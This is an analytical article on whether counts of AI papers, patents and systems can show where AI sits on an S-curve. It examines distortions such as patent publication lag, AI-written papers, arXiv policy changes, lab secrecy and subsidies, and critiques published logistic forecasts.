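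Generative AI, a much newer category, has the same problem. In 2024 WIPO reported about 54,000 generative AI inventions published between 2014 and 2023, more than 14,000 of them in 2023. IFI CLAIMS's figures imply about 48,000 applications in 2025. If WIPO's 2023 count had grown by 44 percent a year, IFI CLAIMS's worldwide rate, it would have reached only about 29,000 by 2025. Much of the remaining gap is probably because WIPO counts patent families and IFI CLAIMS counts applications. The two organisations also use different search terms.

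### AI in the other sciences

Most of the papers discussed so far are about AI or computing. Papers that use AI in other sciences, for example to classify cells, are increasing faster. Stanford HAI counted 63,547 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2024 and about 80,150 in 2025, using the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. That 26 percent growth is four times the latest rate for AI papers within computer science, although the databases and years differ. AI-related papers grew by 27 to 28 percent in the physical and life sciences and by about 23 percent in earth science.

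Stanford HAI estimates that AI now accounts for between 5.8 and 8.8 percent of scientific output, depending on the field, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. Unlike a count of papers, a share can't pass 100 percent, which gives forecasters an upper bound. The actual limit may be well below that, since plenty of research doesn't need AI.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed the same spread over a longer period. It covered biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. A language model trained to find papers that use AI identified 310,957 among 41.3 million published from 1980 to 2025, or 0.75 percent. The share of papers using AI rose about 11-fold in geology and 52-fold in biology. The share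 of researchers using it rose more, 135-fold in geology and 362-fold in physics.

Growth also sped up with each of the three eras Hao and colleagues define: machine learning, deep learning and generative AI. These growth rates are averages over long periods, so they would hide a slump like the one in the late 1980s. The model's F1 score against expert labels was 0.875 overall and at least 0.85 in each era. This supports the trend, because a classifier that worked well only on recent papers would have overstated the growth.

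The definition of "using AI" is a bigger worry than the classifier's accuracy. One of the methods Hao and colleagues found most often is principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer variables that statisticians have used since 1901. Counting it as AI is defensible, because machine-learning textbooks teach it, but many scientists who use it would not call their work AI research. A stricter definition would give a smaller total in the early decades and therefore a steeper rise.

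Adding these papers to the AI literature would make the field look younger, because a fast-growing count would join a slower one. It would also combine papers whose growth may have different limits. Papers that develop AI methods could dwindle if researchers run out of good ideas, while papers that apply AI could keep multiplying for years as more laboratories take up existing tools. Hao and colleagues also found that the papers using AI covered 4.63 percent less topical ground than other papers in the same sciences, and that they clustered where data are plentiful. The supply of suitable data could therefore limit the number of applied papers, even if AI methods keep improving.

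## What distorts the counts for AI

Counting errors alter a technology's apparent stage only if they change over time. Extra documents in recent years make growth look stronger, which raises the fitted ceiling and makes the field look younger than it is, while missing documents in those years make the field look older. AI's counts contain both kinds of error, mostly in the last few years of data, which strongly influence where a fitted curve bends.

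### Patents that are not yet public

Patent applications are usually published 18 months after the first filing, so an analyst who dates inventions by first filing can expect to see about half of those from 2025 and none from 2026 at the end of 2026. The cutoff is less sharp in practice because some applicants ask for early publication and databases take time to load new records. Statisticians call this undercounting of recent years right truncation.

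Suppose patent applications in a field grow by 25 percent a year, and the analyst can see 70 percent of those filed in the fourth year and 20 percent of those filed in the fifth.

| Year | Applications filed | Applications seen | True running total | Running total seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 125 | 125 | 225 | 225 |
| 3 | 156 | 156 | 381 | 381 |
| 4 | 195 | 137 | 576 | 518 |
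| 5 | 244 | 49 | 820 | 567 |

The analyst sees a false peak in year 3. The running total is also misleading. A logistic curve with a ceiling of about 600 fits the visible total with an R² of 0.999, so the field appears to be at 94 percent of its ceiling, which the common cut-offs label as saturation. But the true total, 820, already exceeds that ceiling.

The simplest remedy is to drop the last two years, but a real slowdown would first show in those years. Another is to divide each recent count by the share of the total that was visible at the same age in the past. Here that gives 137/0.7 = 196 and 49/0.2 = 245, which are almost exactly right. But the result is sensitive to the assumed share. If the analyst assumes that 25 percent of the last year is visible instead of 20, the estimate for that year drops to 196, the same as the year before, and growth seems to have stopped.

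Counting by publication date avoids the false peak but shifts the whole series about a year and a half later, which makes a technology look younger. For example, WIPO counted 14,000 generative AI inventions published in 2023. With the usual delay, applicants would have first filed them between mid-2021 and mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out.

Papers on arXiv are almost free of this problem. Most appear within a day or so. According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv gives each paper an identifier in the month it announces the paper and cannot back-date the identifier. A paper that moderators delay counts towards a later month, so late arrivals can't explain why arXiv's total for January 2019 later rose by 6 percent. Moving papers between subjects is a more likely cause.

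### Papers written with AI

Language models can raise the number of papers by saving authors time, or by producing papers that nobody would otherwise have written. Either way, the extra papers are recent, so they make the literature look younger.

Liang and colleagues estimate how much text is AI-assisted by comparing how often words occur. Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of sentences that people wrote before ChatGPT, in 11 percent of sentences that a model wrote, and in 3 percent of this year's sentences. Then about a fifth of this year's sentences came from a model. The real method uses many words at once and finds the share of model-written text that makes the observed frequencies most likely. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) includes their study of 1,121,912 papers up to September 2024, in which AI-modified text grew fastest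 in computer science. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) collects estimates that, by that month, such text made up about 23 percent of computer science abstracts on arXiv and 9 percent in the Nature group's journals.

Estimates vary a lot with the method. The same collection lists 35 percent for computer science abstracts in January 2024, eight months before the 23 percent figure, and 7 percent for full papers in November 2023. Numbers from different detectors therefore can't reliably show a rise or fall. Elazar and Antoniak (2026) offer a safer comparison in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They ran two detectors on titles and abstracts over several years. In computer science, excluding surveys and position papers, the estimate from the word-frequency method rose from 6.2 percent in 2023 to 18.9 percent in 2025, and the estimate from Pangram, a commercial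 detector, rose from 2.7 to 23.3 percent. They also tested both on papers from 2020 to 2022. Pangram flagged none of these, while the word-frequency method flagged 1.9 percent of ordinary papers and 13.1 percent of reviews, so they corrected that method's later figures.

If nobody would have written any of the 23 percent without AI, removing them from arXiv's 136,823 computer science papers for 2025 would leave about 105,000, and annual growth since 2022 would fall from 25 to about 14 percent. The real effect is probably much smaller, since many authors use a model only to polish the English of a paper they would have written anyway. On the other hand, using a model to write code also saves authors time, and this does not show in the abstract.

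In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tried to measure directly how much AI adds to researchers' output. They dated each author's adoption of AI to the first month a detector flagged one of the author's abstracts as AI-written, then compared output before and after. Adopters on arXiv posted 36.2 percent more papers after adoption. The gain ranged from 23.7 to 89.3 percent across fields and authors' backgrounds.

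Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet object, in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), that dating adoption from an author's first flagged paper makes output appear to rise even if AI has no effect. For example, an author might post either no papers or two each month, with equal probability, while a detector flags one paper in five at random. The months before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, so they include more than their share of empty months and average 0.78 papers. Later months average 1. Output seems to rise by 28 percent although nothing has changed. The three economists found the same pattern in real arXiv records when they flagged papers at random, when they flagged neutral words, and when they looked only at years before ChatGPT.

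*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), a reply to the comment, disputes the tests that used random and neutral flags. If AI raises output, adopters post a burst of papers, and their first flagged paper is likely to fall in that burst whatever the flag. Most of the supposedly false adopters would then be real. This is a fair point, but it can't apply to the years before ChatGPT, when authors had no such tool. So the dating rule probably accounts for some of the 36 percent.

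In *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (2026), the Imperial College London physicist Contaldi looks for dates when the growth of arXiv's monthly totals changed, rather than using detectors. Papers with no computer science listing grew by 8.1 percent a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-run rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on the number of papers in other fields. The change came after companies released models in late 2025 that could carry out long tasks on their own. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number of papers with no computer science listing was 17 percent above trend. Mathematics papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. About two thirds of that growth came from a larger number of authors, and a smaller part came from prolific submitters.

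Over the same ten months, AI's own arXiv categories were below their trends, Artificial Intelligence by 5 percent and computational linguistics by 21 percent. This is fairly good evidence that the 2026 surge has inflated AI's counts much less than those of mathematics. It is weaker evidence about 2023 to 2025, because the trend for the Artificial Intelligence category, 47 percent a year, starts in 2022 and already includes any steady inflation since ChatGPT. Other fields grew normally, which suggests that this inflation was small, but computer scientists took up AI writing tools faster than most researchers.

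A company can now add papers to the literature with almost no human authors. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The release equalled about 9 percent of the mathematics papers that arXiv received in September. These mathematics papers would enter a count of AI research only if it also included papers that use AI, as Hao and colleagues' does. But if a company released machine learning papers on this scale, that year's count would depend partly on its decision to publish.

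### What arXiv turns away

On 31 October 2025 arXiv began requiring peer review before it would accept surveys and position papers in computer science. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that it was receiving "hundreds of review articles every month", which language models had made easy to produce. According to The Decoder, such papers were never an official part of arXiv's content, but moderators had accepted some at their discretion. Such a rule lowers the counts for recent years, so it makes the field look more mature.

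New computer science papers fell from 13,732 in October 2025 to 11,386 in November and 10,905 in December, which looks like an effect of the rule. arXiv's yearly pages, including *Article statistics for 2018*, *Article statistics for 2019*, *Article statistics for 2022* and *Article statistics for 2025*, allow a comparison with the same months in other years.

| Year | October | November | December | Change, October to November | The same per weekday | Change, October to December |
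|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3,583 | 3,889 | 3,191 | +9% | +13% | −11% |
| 2019 | 4,461 | 4,283 | 3,788 | −4% | +5% | −15% |
| 2022 | 7,339 | 6,530 | 5,305 | −11% | −15% | −28% |
| 2025 | 13,732 | 11,386 | 10,905 | −17% | −5% | −21% |

December is always lower than October, and the fall in 2025 was smaller than in 2022. The fall from October to November was larger in 2025 than in the other three years, but November 2025 had only 20 weekdays against 23 in October. Contaldi's fits suggest that computer science submissions rise less than proportionately with the number of weekdays, so the November fall, adjusted for weekdays, is between 5 and 17 percent. In 2022, with no new rule, it was between 11 and 15 percent. Three comparison years are not many, but the 2025 dip can be explained without the rule.

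If the rule kept out 500 papers a month, it would have cut October's total by less than 4 percent, but the effect on particular categories could be much larger. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2 percent of the papers in Computers and Society as reviews or position papers, 15.8 percent in Artificial Intelligence, 5.7 percent in Machine Learning and 2.4 percent in Computer Vision. Losing all such papers would cause a one-time drop of 16 percent in the Artificial Intelligence count, equal to about five months of growth at 47 percent a year. The actual loss must be smaller, since authors can still post reviews that a journal or conference has accepted.

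The rule also complicates Contaldi's finding about AI's own categories, because it began a month before the period in which the Artificial Intelligence category was 5 percent below trend. A loss of reviews could have hidden a rise of about the same size in other AI-written papers.

Elazar and Antoniak criticise the rule for missing most AI-written papers, which therefore stay in the count. Reviews were more likely than ordinary papers to show signs of AI writing, but there are so many more ordinary papers that almost six of them showed such signs for every review that did.

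In July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that do not exist, now also risk a year's suspension from arXiv. From 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap and counts 40,363 papers in September 2026, about twice the 20,569 of September 2024. So far the limit has not reduced the monthly total, which Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put at 42,000 for October. Contaldi had expected little effect, because only 23.5 percent of September's mathematics papers had an author with three or more papers that month.

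SocArXiv, a preprint server for social science, rejected most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, according to its director, Cohen (2026). Authors rejected by one server may submit to another or give up. Such policies move papers between databases at times unrelated to the research.

Rejections would distort arXiv's growth figures more seriously if they became common. In 2022 Scientific American reported that moderators held back about 6 percent of submissions and rejected about 2 percent. If the rejection rate rose to 10 percent within a year in which submissions grew 25 percent, the number of posted papers would grow only about 15 percent.

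### Work that laboratories keep back

The companies with the strongest AI systems have become more reluctant to publish how those systems work. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method for reasons of competition and safety. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that Google would hold back papers until the work had become a product. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind was delaying generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months.

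Secrecy makes a field look older, but it has little effect on the totals. The AI Index lists 258,000 AI papers for 2024, so even 2,000 withheld papers would be less than 1 percent. Delaying publication also has a limited effect. If a laboratory's output grows by 25 percent a year and it starts holding every paper for six months, its annual count stays about 11 percent lower than it would be without the delay, but its growth rate soon returns to normal.

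The bigger problem is that a count ignores how much each paper discloses. The GPT-4 report doesn't explain its method in full, but it counts as one paper, the same as a report that does. The total can therefore grow smoothly while details of the work closest to the frontier go unpublished, and no correction to the total would reveal this.

Patents have a similar gap, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI file few or none. American law also lets an applicant who files only in the United States keep the application secret until the patent office grants it. If the office never grants it, the invention never appears in the record.

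### Patent law and subsidies

In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. Many AI inventions are methods of calculation, so examiners can reject them on this ground. *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), a study by the US patent office, found that in the 18 months after the ruling, examiners in 33 affected areas of technology were 31 percent more likely to reject an application as ineligible in their first decision. The office issued more lenient guidance in January 2019, and within a year such rejections became 25 percent less likely.

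The *Alice* ruling would have made AI look more mature in American patent grants after 2014, just as deep learning was taking off, and the 2019 guidance would then have made it look less mature. Some of the steep rise in American AI grants from 2018 to 2023 may be a recovery from *Alice*, although growth in the research itself is surely the main cause. In 2025, a federal appeals court tightened the rules again for machine learning, ruling in *Recentive v. Fox* that applying generic machine learning to a new kind of data is not patentable.

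Chinese policy matters more for the world total, because China received about 70 percent of the AI patents granted in 2023, according to the AI Index. Chinese local governments used to refund filing fees and pay bonuses for patents. In *Patent statistics* (2015), Dang and Motohashi estimated that these programmes had raised the number of patents by more than 30 percent. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to end subsidies for applications by June of that year and all other patent subsidies by 2025.

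As subsidies spread, they made patenting look earlier on its growth curve, and their withdrawal should make it look later. Nobody has a direct estimate of the effect for AI, but an example shows how large it could be. Suppose that 70 of every 100 AI patents are Chinese and that subsidies had raised the Chinese number by 30 percent. Without subsidies, there would be 54 Chinese patents and 84 in total. If that loss were spread over four years, a true growth rate of 29 percent a year would appear as about 23 percent.

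A drop in Chinese filings has already produced a false peak in worldwide patent applications across all fields. WIPO reported that applications in China fell by 9.2 percent in 2019, the first fall in 24 years, as the government pushed for quality over quantity. The world total fell by 3 percent that year, although filings outside China rose. Both the Chinese and world totals grew again in 2020.

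## S-curves fitted to AI's counts

The fullest attempt to place AI on an S-curve is by Jin and colleagues, who put the fastest point of the current wave in 2024 and its end between 2035 and 2040. They started from AI's history of booms and slumps and supposed that each boom follows its own logistic curve, which begins before the previous one has finished. The running total is then the sum of the waves:

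y(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ its midpoint and wᵢ its width in years, the inverse of the growth rate k. Three waves and a starting constant make ten parameters. Jin and colleagues estimated them from 60 yearly totals of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023.

| Wave | Ceiling (systems) | Midpoint | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 1957.3 | 2.3 |
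| Second | 63 | 1993.3 | 7.3 |
| Third | 1,665 | 2024.5 | 4.3 |

They treat a wave as finished two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97 percent of its ceiling. One standard deviation is πw/√3, or about 1.8 times the width w. By this rule, the third wave finishes in 2040. They also fitted a single logistic curve to AI papers on arXiv from 2008 to 2023. Its midpoint is 2024.9, and by the same rule it finishes in 2036.

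They base their conclusion about a singularity on the shape of the curve. They associate a singularity with exponential growth, and logistic curves fit the counts better than an exponential does.

### How firm the 2024 peak is

The exponential was bound to fit badly because it had to cover seventy years that included two slumps, so its poor fit does not settle whether the present wave is exponential. For science as a whole, a chain of exponentials with different growth rates fit clearly better than a single logistic curve, but Jin and colleagues did not try such a chain.

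They also tried a log-periodic power law, a formula from the study of financial bubbles in which growth typically speeds up towards a critical date. They scored each formula with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. On the total number of systems, the bubble formula scored 168.9 and the three-wave formula scored 168.6. Statisticians usually treat a gap this small as no evidence either way. On systems from universities alone, the three-wave formula scored clearly better.

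A bigger problem is that the forecast changes when the same data are split by type of developer. Jin and colleagues also fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between the two. In 2023 these curves add up to about 768 systems, against 771 on the curve for the total, so the three groups cover nearly everything. But their ceilings add up to only about 1,250, against 1,740 for the total, and their combined forecast for 2040 is about 1,250 systems instead of about 1,700. The midpoints of the current wave for the three groups are 2017.6, 2022.8 and 2021.7, so their sum grows fastest in about 2022, two years before the published peak.

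The 95 percent confidence bands around the forecast do not include this kind of uncertainty. Jin and colleagues adapted their formula from straight-line regression:

s = √(σ² · (1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σxᵢ²))

Here σ² is the variance of the errors around the fitted curve, n is the number of data points and x is the year. The formula has no term for uncertainty in the ceiling, the midpoint or the width. With their values of σ² = 14.46 and n = 60, the band for 2040 extends only one or two systems either side of 1,700.

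The earlier waves in the model give a better idea of the uncertainty. A forecaster who knew the first two waves exactly but nothing of the third would have expected the total to level off near 79 systems. By 2023 the total was about ten times that. Jin and colleagues say their forecast holds only if no fundamental innovation arrives, but on their account the last one caused that increase.

They also offer a physical reason for a slowdown. Logistic curves fitted to the number of internet users and to the average number of transistors on new graphics chips both come close to their ceilings after 2035, and they take this as a sign that training data and computing power will become scarce. This is a better kind of argument than the fit to AI systems because it specifies what would limit growth, and the world's population does limit the number of internet users. But existing users keep producing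 text and images, and a company can buy more chips when each chip stops improving.

### The papers that arrived after 2023

The curves for arXiv papers are easier to check, because more than two years of new papers have been posted since the data ended. The clearest case is Computation and Language, arXiv's category for language research. Its fitted curve has a ceiling of 34,420 papers, a midpoint of 2022.2 and a width of 2.13 years, which implies the following numbers.

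| Year | Papers to date | New papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16,400 | 3,900 |
| 2023 | 20,400 | 4,000 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 3,700 |
| 2025 | 27,100 | 3,100 |

arXiv's listing for the category, *Authors and titles for 2025*, has 23,690 entries, nearly eight times the 3,100 on the curve. But some of these are cross-lists from other categories. *Authors and titles for Mar 2025* gives 13,100 entries for all of computer science, which is exactly the 11,778 papers plus 1,322 cross-lists that *Article statistics for 2025* gives for that month. Jin and colleagues do not say whether their own counts include cross-lists.

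If their counts exclude cross-lists, 87 percent of the language entries would have to be cross-lists for the curve to be right. The share is 10 percent in computer science as a whole, but it must be higher for a single category, since many machine learning papers also appear under language. If half the language entries were cross-lists, the category would have received about 11,800 papers of its own in 2025, almost four times the forecast.

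Part of this gap probably existed before the forecast began. *Authors and titles for cs.CL in Feb 2024* lists 2,112 entries for a single month. Even if half were cross-lists, about 1,050 papers arrived that month, compared with about 300 on the curve. Output can't have more than tripled in the two months after the data ended, so Jin and colleagues were probably counting a narrower set of papers. The ceiling of 34,420 therefore doesn't indicate how many language papers arXiv will receive, but the listings can't be used to measure the forecast's error for the papers it covered.

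Comparing growth rates avoids this problem, since a steady undercount does not affect them. On the fitted curves, the yearly number of language papers falls by 22 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the yearly number of all AI papers rises by 32 percent. Computer science papers on arXiv rose by 95 percent over the same period, from 70,084 in 2022 (*Article statistics for 2022*) to 136,823 in 2025. AI papers probably grew faster, since Lu and colleagues found that AI's share of computer science publications rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025. So the curve for all AI papers was too flat, whatever set of papers Jin and colleagues counted.

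Software engineering gives a similar result. The blog Shape of Code (2026) reports 15,899 arXiv papers in that category between January 2022 and early 2026, while Jin and colleagues' curve predicts about 5,300 for that period. Adding the actual number to the 5,400 papers that the curve gives up to the end of 2021 makes about 21,300. This is already above the fitted ceiling of 20,282, which the curve was not expected to approach until the late 2030s. The doubt about what Jin and colleagues counted applies here too.

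Papers written by language models account for only part of the excess over the fitted curve. Without the papers that detectors flag as AI-written, the computer science total would still have risen by about 50 percent since 2022.

The best defence for Jin and colleagues is that their model allows for new waves, so the extra papers could belong to a fourth wave that began after 2023, for example with systems that work through long tasks on their own. But they describe large language models as an extension of deep learning, and they expect the next wave to need a theoretical breakthrough. If a surplus of papers were enough to prove that a new wave had started, no count could ever contradict the forecast. They sensibly intended to refit the model every year. A refit with the same search would show whether the third wave's ceiling has moved.

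### The ceiling a forecaster would have found in 2022

arXiv's totals for computer science allow a test that does not depend on anyone's search terms. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate k·(1 − y/L) falls in a straight line to zero as y rises, so its values at two different sizes are enough to locate the ceiling. The test below uses the number of papers per year, which assumes that yearly output will level off and not that the literature will end.

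1. From 2018 to 2020 the yearly number rose from 38,163 to 59,288. The logarithm of their ratio, divided by two years, gives a growth rate of 0.220 a year. The typical size in that period (the geometric mean) was about 47,600 papers a year.
2. From 2020 to 2022 it rose to 70,084. The growth rate was 0.084 at a typical size of about 64,500.
3. Growth therefore fell by 0.137 while the size rose by 16,900. At that pace, the remaining 0.084 disappears after another 10,300 papers.
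4. The ceiling is 64,500 + 10,300, or about 75,000 papers a year.

The 2025 total was 82 percent above that ceiling.

A careful forecaster might have doubted this line in 2022 because it implies a k of about 0.6, meaning that the number of papers would have grown by more than 80 percent a year when the field was small. The fastest growth over any stretch since 1998 was 36 percent a year. The forecaster could also have used more of the record. The next table repeats the exercise at three dates, once with only the last two periods of growth and once with a straight line through every period since 2011 (2011–2013, 2013–2018, 2018–2020, 2020–2022 and 2022–2025).

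| Data up to | Ceiling from the last two periods | Ceiling from all periods since 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None, growth was rising | 226,000 |
| 2022 | 75,000 | 105,000 |
| 2025 | None, growth was rising | 309,000 |

The longer record gives a less extreme estimate in 2022, but its ceiling is still too low. Two years of slow growth cut the estimate by more than half, and three years of fast growth then nearly tripled it. The estimate of 309,000 is no more reliable than the other two.

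*KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026), which describes a tool for finding promising papers, reports the same slowdown and recovery in computer science papers on arXiv. It forecasts arXiv's totals with four growth models, tests each on five overlapping twelve-month periods of held-out data, and extends the forecasts to 2030 and 2035. It concludes that the long-range totals are sensitive to the assumed law of growth. Twelve-month tests are too short to settle which law is right.

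### Other fits to AI's patents, ideas and uses

Rusek, Kleszcz and Cabellos-Aparicio (2022), in *Bayesian inference of spatial and temporal relations in AI patents*, fitted S-curves to 10,759 AI patent families from European Union countries, including Britain, published between 1990 and September 2021. A single logistic curve fitted poorly because deep learning had restarted growth around 2012, but the sum of two logistic curves fitted much better. Their analysis suggested that patenting would soon slow down.

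Rusek and colleagues treated each patent as a dated event and let the logistic curve set the expected number of patents so far. This avoids the usual approach of fitting a running total, whose errors carry over from year to year. Their method also gives a probability distribution for the ceiling, which Jin and colleagues' bands do not provide, although it uses a fast approximation of a kind that often understates uncertainty. Their forecast has come closer to success than any of the other fits. American AI patenting did level off after 2023, but their forecast was for Europe. They published their query, so anyone with access to the database could check the forecast.

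Lu and colleagues' ceilings apply to ideas in circulation, not to papers, and they come from few data points. For each cycle they estimated six parameters: a starting level, a ceiling, a growth rate, a midpoint, the year decline begins and a rate of decline. The cycle from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly values, and a curve with as many parameters as data points can fit them closely whether or not a ceiling exists.

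Their definitions could also produce a false downturn at the end of the series. An idea is stable in a given year only if at least ten papers use it in both that year and the next, and it is counted as dead after three years without being stable. The records stop in December 2025, so no idea can yet qualify as stable for 2025, and any idea that failed in 2023 and 2024 would automatically be counted as dead. Unless Lu and colleagues ended the series earlier, the last point would bend downwards even if nothing had changed. The general pattern of rise and decline has better support. It holds up under different ways of extracting ideas from text, and they found a similar cycle in structural biology after two breakthroughs in working out the shapes of proteins.

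Some researchers have modelled AI's counts without assuming a ceiling. Hao and colleagues fitted a separate exponential for each era to the share of papers using AI in each of the natural sciences. The data lie close to straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but a share cannot grow exponentially forever. Gan and Sun (2026), in *AI and technology life cycles*, forecast AI patents and papers with ARIMA models. They found that companies' patents concentrate on engineering improvements while academic papers emphasise disruptive algorithms, which is a reason to expect the two counts to follow different curves.

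### Plateaus that move and booms that collapse

Two recent models try to explain why growth stops and starts again. Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, writes the change in the yearly output of knowledge, v, as

v' = a·v²·(1 − b·v) − c·v

The first term is squared because new knowledge helps produce more knowledge. On its own, this term would make v infinite within a finite time. The factor in brackets slows growth to represent limited resources and environmental damage, and c is the rate at which knowledge becomes obsolete or gets lost in noise. When the slowing and the losses are weak enough, and output starts high enough to overcome them, v follows an S-curve up to a plateau near 1/b.

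Dolgonosov fitted this equation to international patent applications in all technologies since 1998 and found a plateau of about 300,000 a year from around 2020. The curve fits those years well, but Dolgonosov expects filings to rise again as engineers adopt AI, which the model would represent as a jump to new parameters. Because the model allows for either a lasting or a temporary plateau, the fit can't predict when growth will resume. Dolgonosov sees no plateau yet in arXiv preprints and considers that record too short to fit.

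*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models each technology as growing logistically towards a ceiling that rises whenever related technologies are ahead of it. The paper then adds supply, demand and investment. The market settles down when investment responds weakly to demand, but booms and crashes repeatedly when the response is strong. In the full model, keeping investment the same but making ceilings rise five times faster in response to related technologies turned a steady market into a chaotic one in which demand eventually collapsed to zero.

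They warn that AI could suffer a new "winter" of this kind, like the one in the 1980s. However, their parameters are illustrative, and they did not fit the model to AI papers or patents. Their closest comparison with data is a visual resemblance to sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership) between 2017 and 2021. Their advice to invest less and share more knowledge between technologies is also hard to derive from the model, because in the full version more sharing can cause the crashes. Still, the model gives a reason why a ceiling estimated from one technology's past may not last, since progress in other technologies can raise it.

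Roman and Bertolotti also mention a 2020 study in which Lee and Oh applied the Bass curve to American AI patents and found that areas of AI had different life cycles. This is consistent with the problem in Jin and colleagues' results, where the total and its parts gave different peaks.

### Papers that mention language models

Shape of Code also tracked the share of software engineering papers on arXiv whose abstracts contain "LLM" or "large language model". This share rose for several years, then peaked or levelled off towards the end of 2025. The share of papers with these terms in their titles seems to have peaked a year earlier.

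This could be an early sign that interest in language models has stopped growing, but a change in the words authors use would explain it at least as well. Titles are short, and authors fill them with the newest terms. When the blog's search also included "AI", "artificial intelligence" and "agent", the share reached about 70 percent in February 2026 and was still rising. Software engineering is also only one category, and its researchers had an unusually direct reason to study tools that write code.

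Shape of Code calculated that at an unchanged pace every software engineering paper would be about language models within 18 months, but expected growth to stop before then. A logistic curve with its ceiling fixed at 100 percent is a simple way to model the slowdown. Going from 70 to 100 percent in 18 months means gaining 20 percentage points a year. On the logistic curve, that pace at a share of 70 percent implies a growth rate k of 0.2/(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.95 a year, which would bring the share to about 91 percent after 18 months. That estimate is probably still too high, because the real ceiling must be below 100 percent.

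## Whether counts track how fast AI improves

The S-curves fitted to AI counts plot the number of papers, patents or systems on the vertical axis. Richard Foster's S-curve plotted performance on the vertical axis and research effort on the horizontal axis. If a paper measures effort more than progress, paper counts belong on Foster's horizontal axis, and a curve of papers against time doesn't measure performance.

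### Effort and results

Economists who study innovation split progress into two factors:

progress = research effort × research productivity

Progress here is the yearly percentage improvement in a technology's performance, and effort is the number of researchers working on it. Economists calculate research productivity by dividing progress by effort, so progress equals effort times productivity by definition. A measure of effort therefore can't show the pace of progress unless productivity stays constant.

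*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, reports that research productivity usually falls over time. In their best-known example, they estimated that keeping up Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Progress per researcher had therefore fallen about 18-fold while chips kept improving at the same rate. They also found rising research effort and falling productivity in the other industries and products they examined.

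Paper counts may not track how fast a technology improves, because improvement depends on both the number of papers and how much each one adds. Suppose a field begins with 1,000 papers a year, each adding 0.03 percentage points to the yearly improvement.

| Case | Papers per year | Improvement per paper (points) | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 0.03 | 30% |
| Papers double, productivity constant | 2,000 | 0.03 | 60% |
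| Papers double, productivity falls by two thirds | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Papers halve, productivity quadruples | 500 | 0.12 | 60% |

Someone who saw only the second column would rank the field's prospects wrongly in the last two cases.

A paper reflects results as well as effort, since reviewers are supposed to reject work that adds nothing. But a count gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as one that improves a single score by half a percent, and the number of papers a field produces depends heavily on how many people work in it and how often their employers expect them to publish. AI writing tools have also weakened the link between effort and the number of papers, since the same effort may now yield more of them.

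### Patents tested against performance

Patents allow a test of this argument, because a group at MIT has compared them with measured performance in many technologies. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, studied 28 technologies that together cover more than 10 percent of American patents. They worked in three steps:

1. For each technology, they took a performance measure that matters to buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar panels, and fitted an exponential to its history. The growth rate of that exponential is the technology's improvement rate.
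2. They collected the technology's patents by looking for overlaps between the American and international classification systems. Milling machines, for example, are the patents that fall in both American class 409 and international class B23C.
3. They calculated ten measures from each set of patents and checked which ones differed between fast-improving and slow-improving technologies.

Benson and Magee used the simple number of patents as their measure of effort and expected technologies with more patents to improve faster, but the relationship turned out to be weak. In a later notice, *Correction*, Benson and Magee (2016) give the correlation as 0.38, with a p-value of 0.043, which means that patent counts account for about 14 percent of the differences in improvement rates. Because they tested ten measures, a p-value just below 0.05 is also fairly weak evidence that the relationship exists.

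The average number of citations a technology's patents receive within three years of publication did much better. Its correlation with the improvement rate was 0.76, which accounts for about 58 percent of the differences in that rate. The average is higher when other inventors find the patents important and use them quickly. Benson and Magee report that it also had predictive power more than ten years ahead. In the corrected table, their best combination of measures accounted for 64 percent of the differences.

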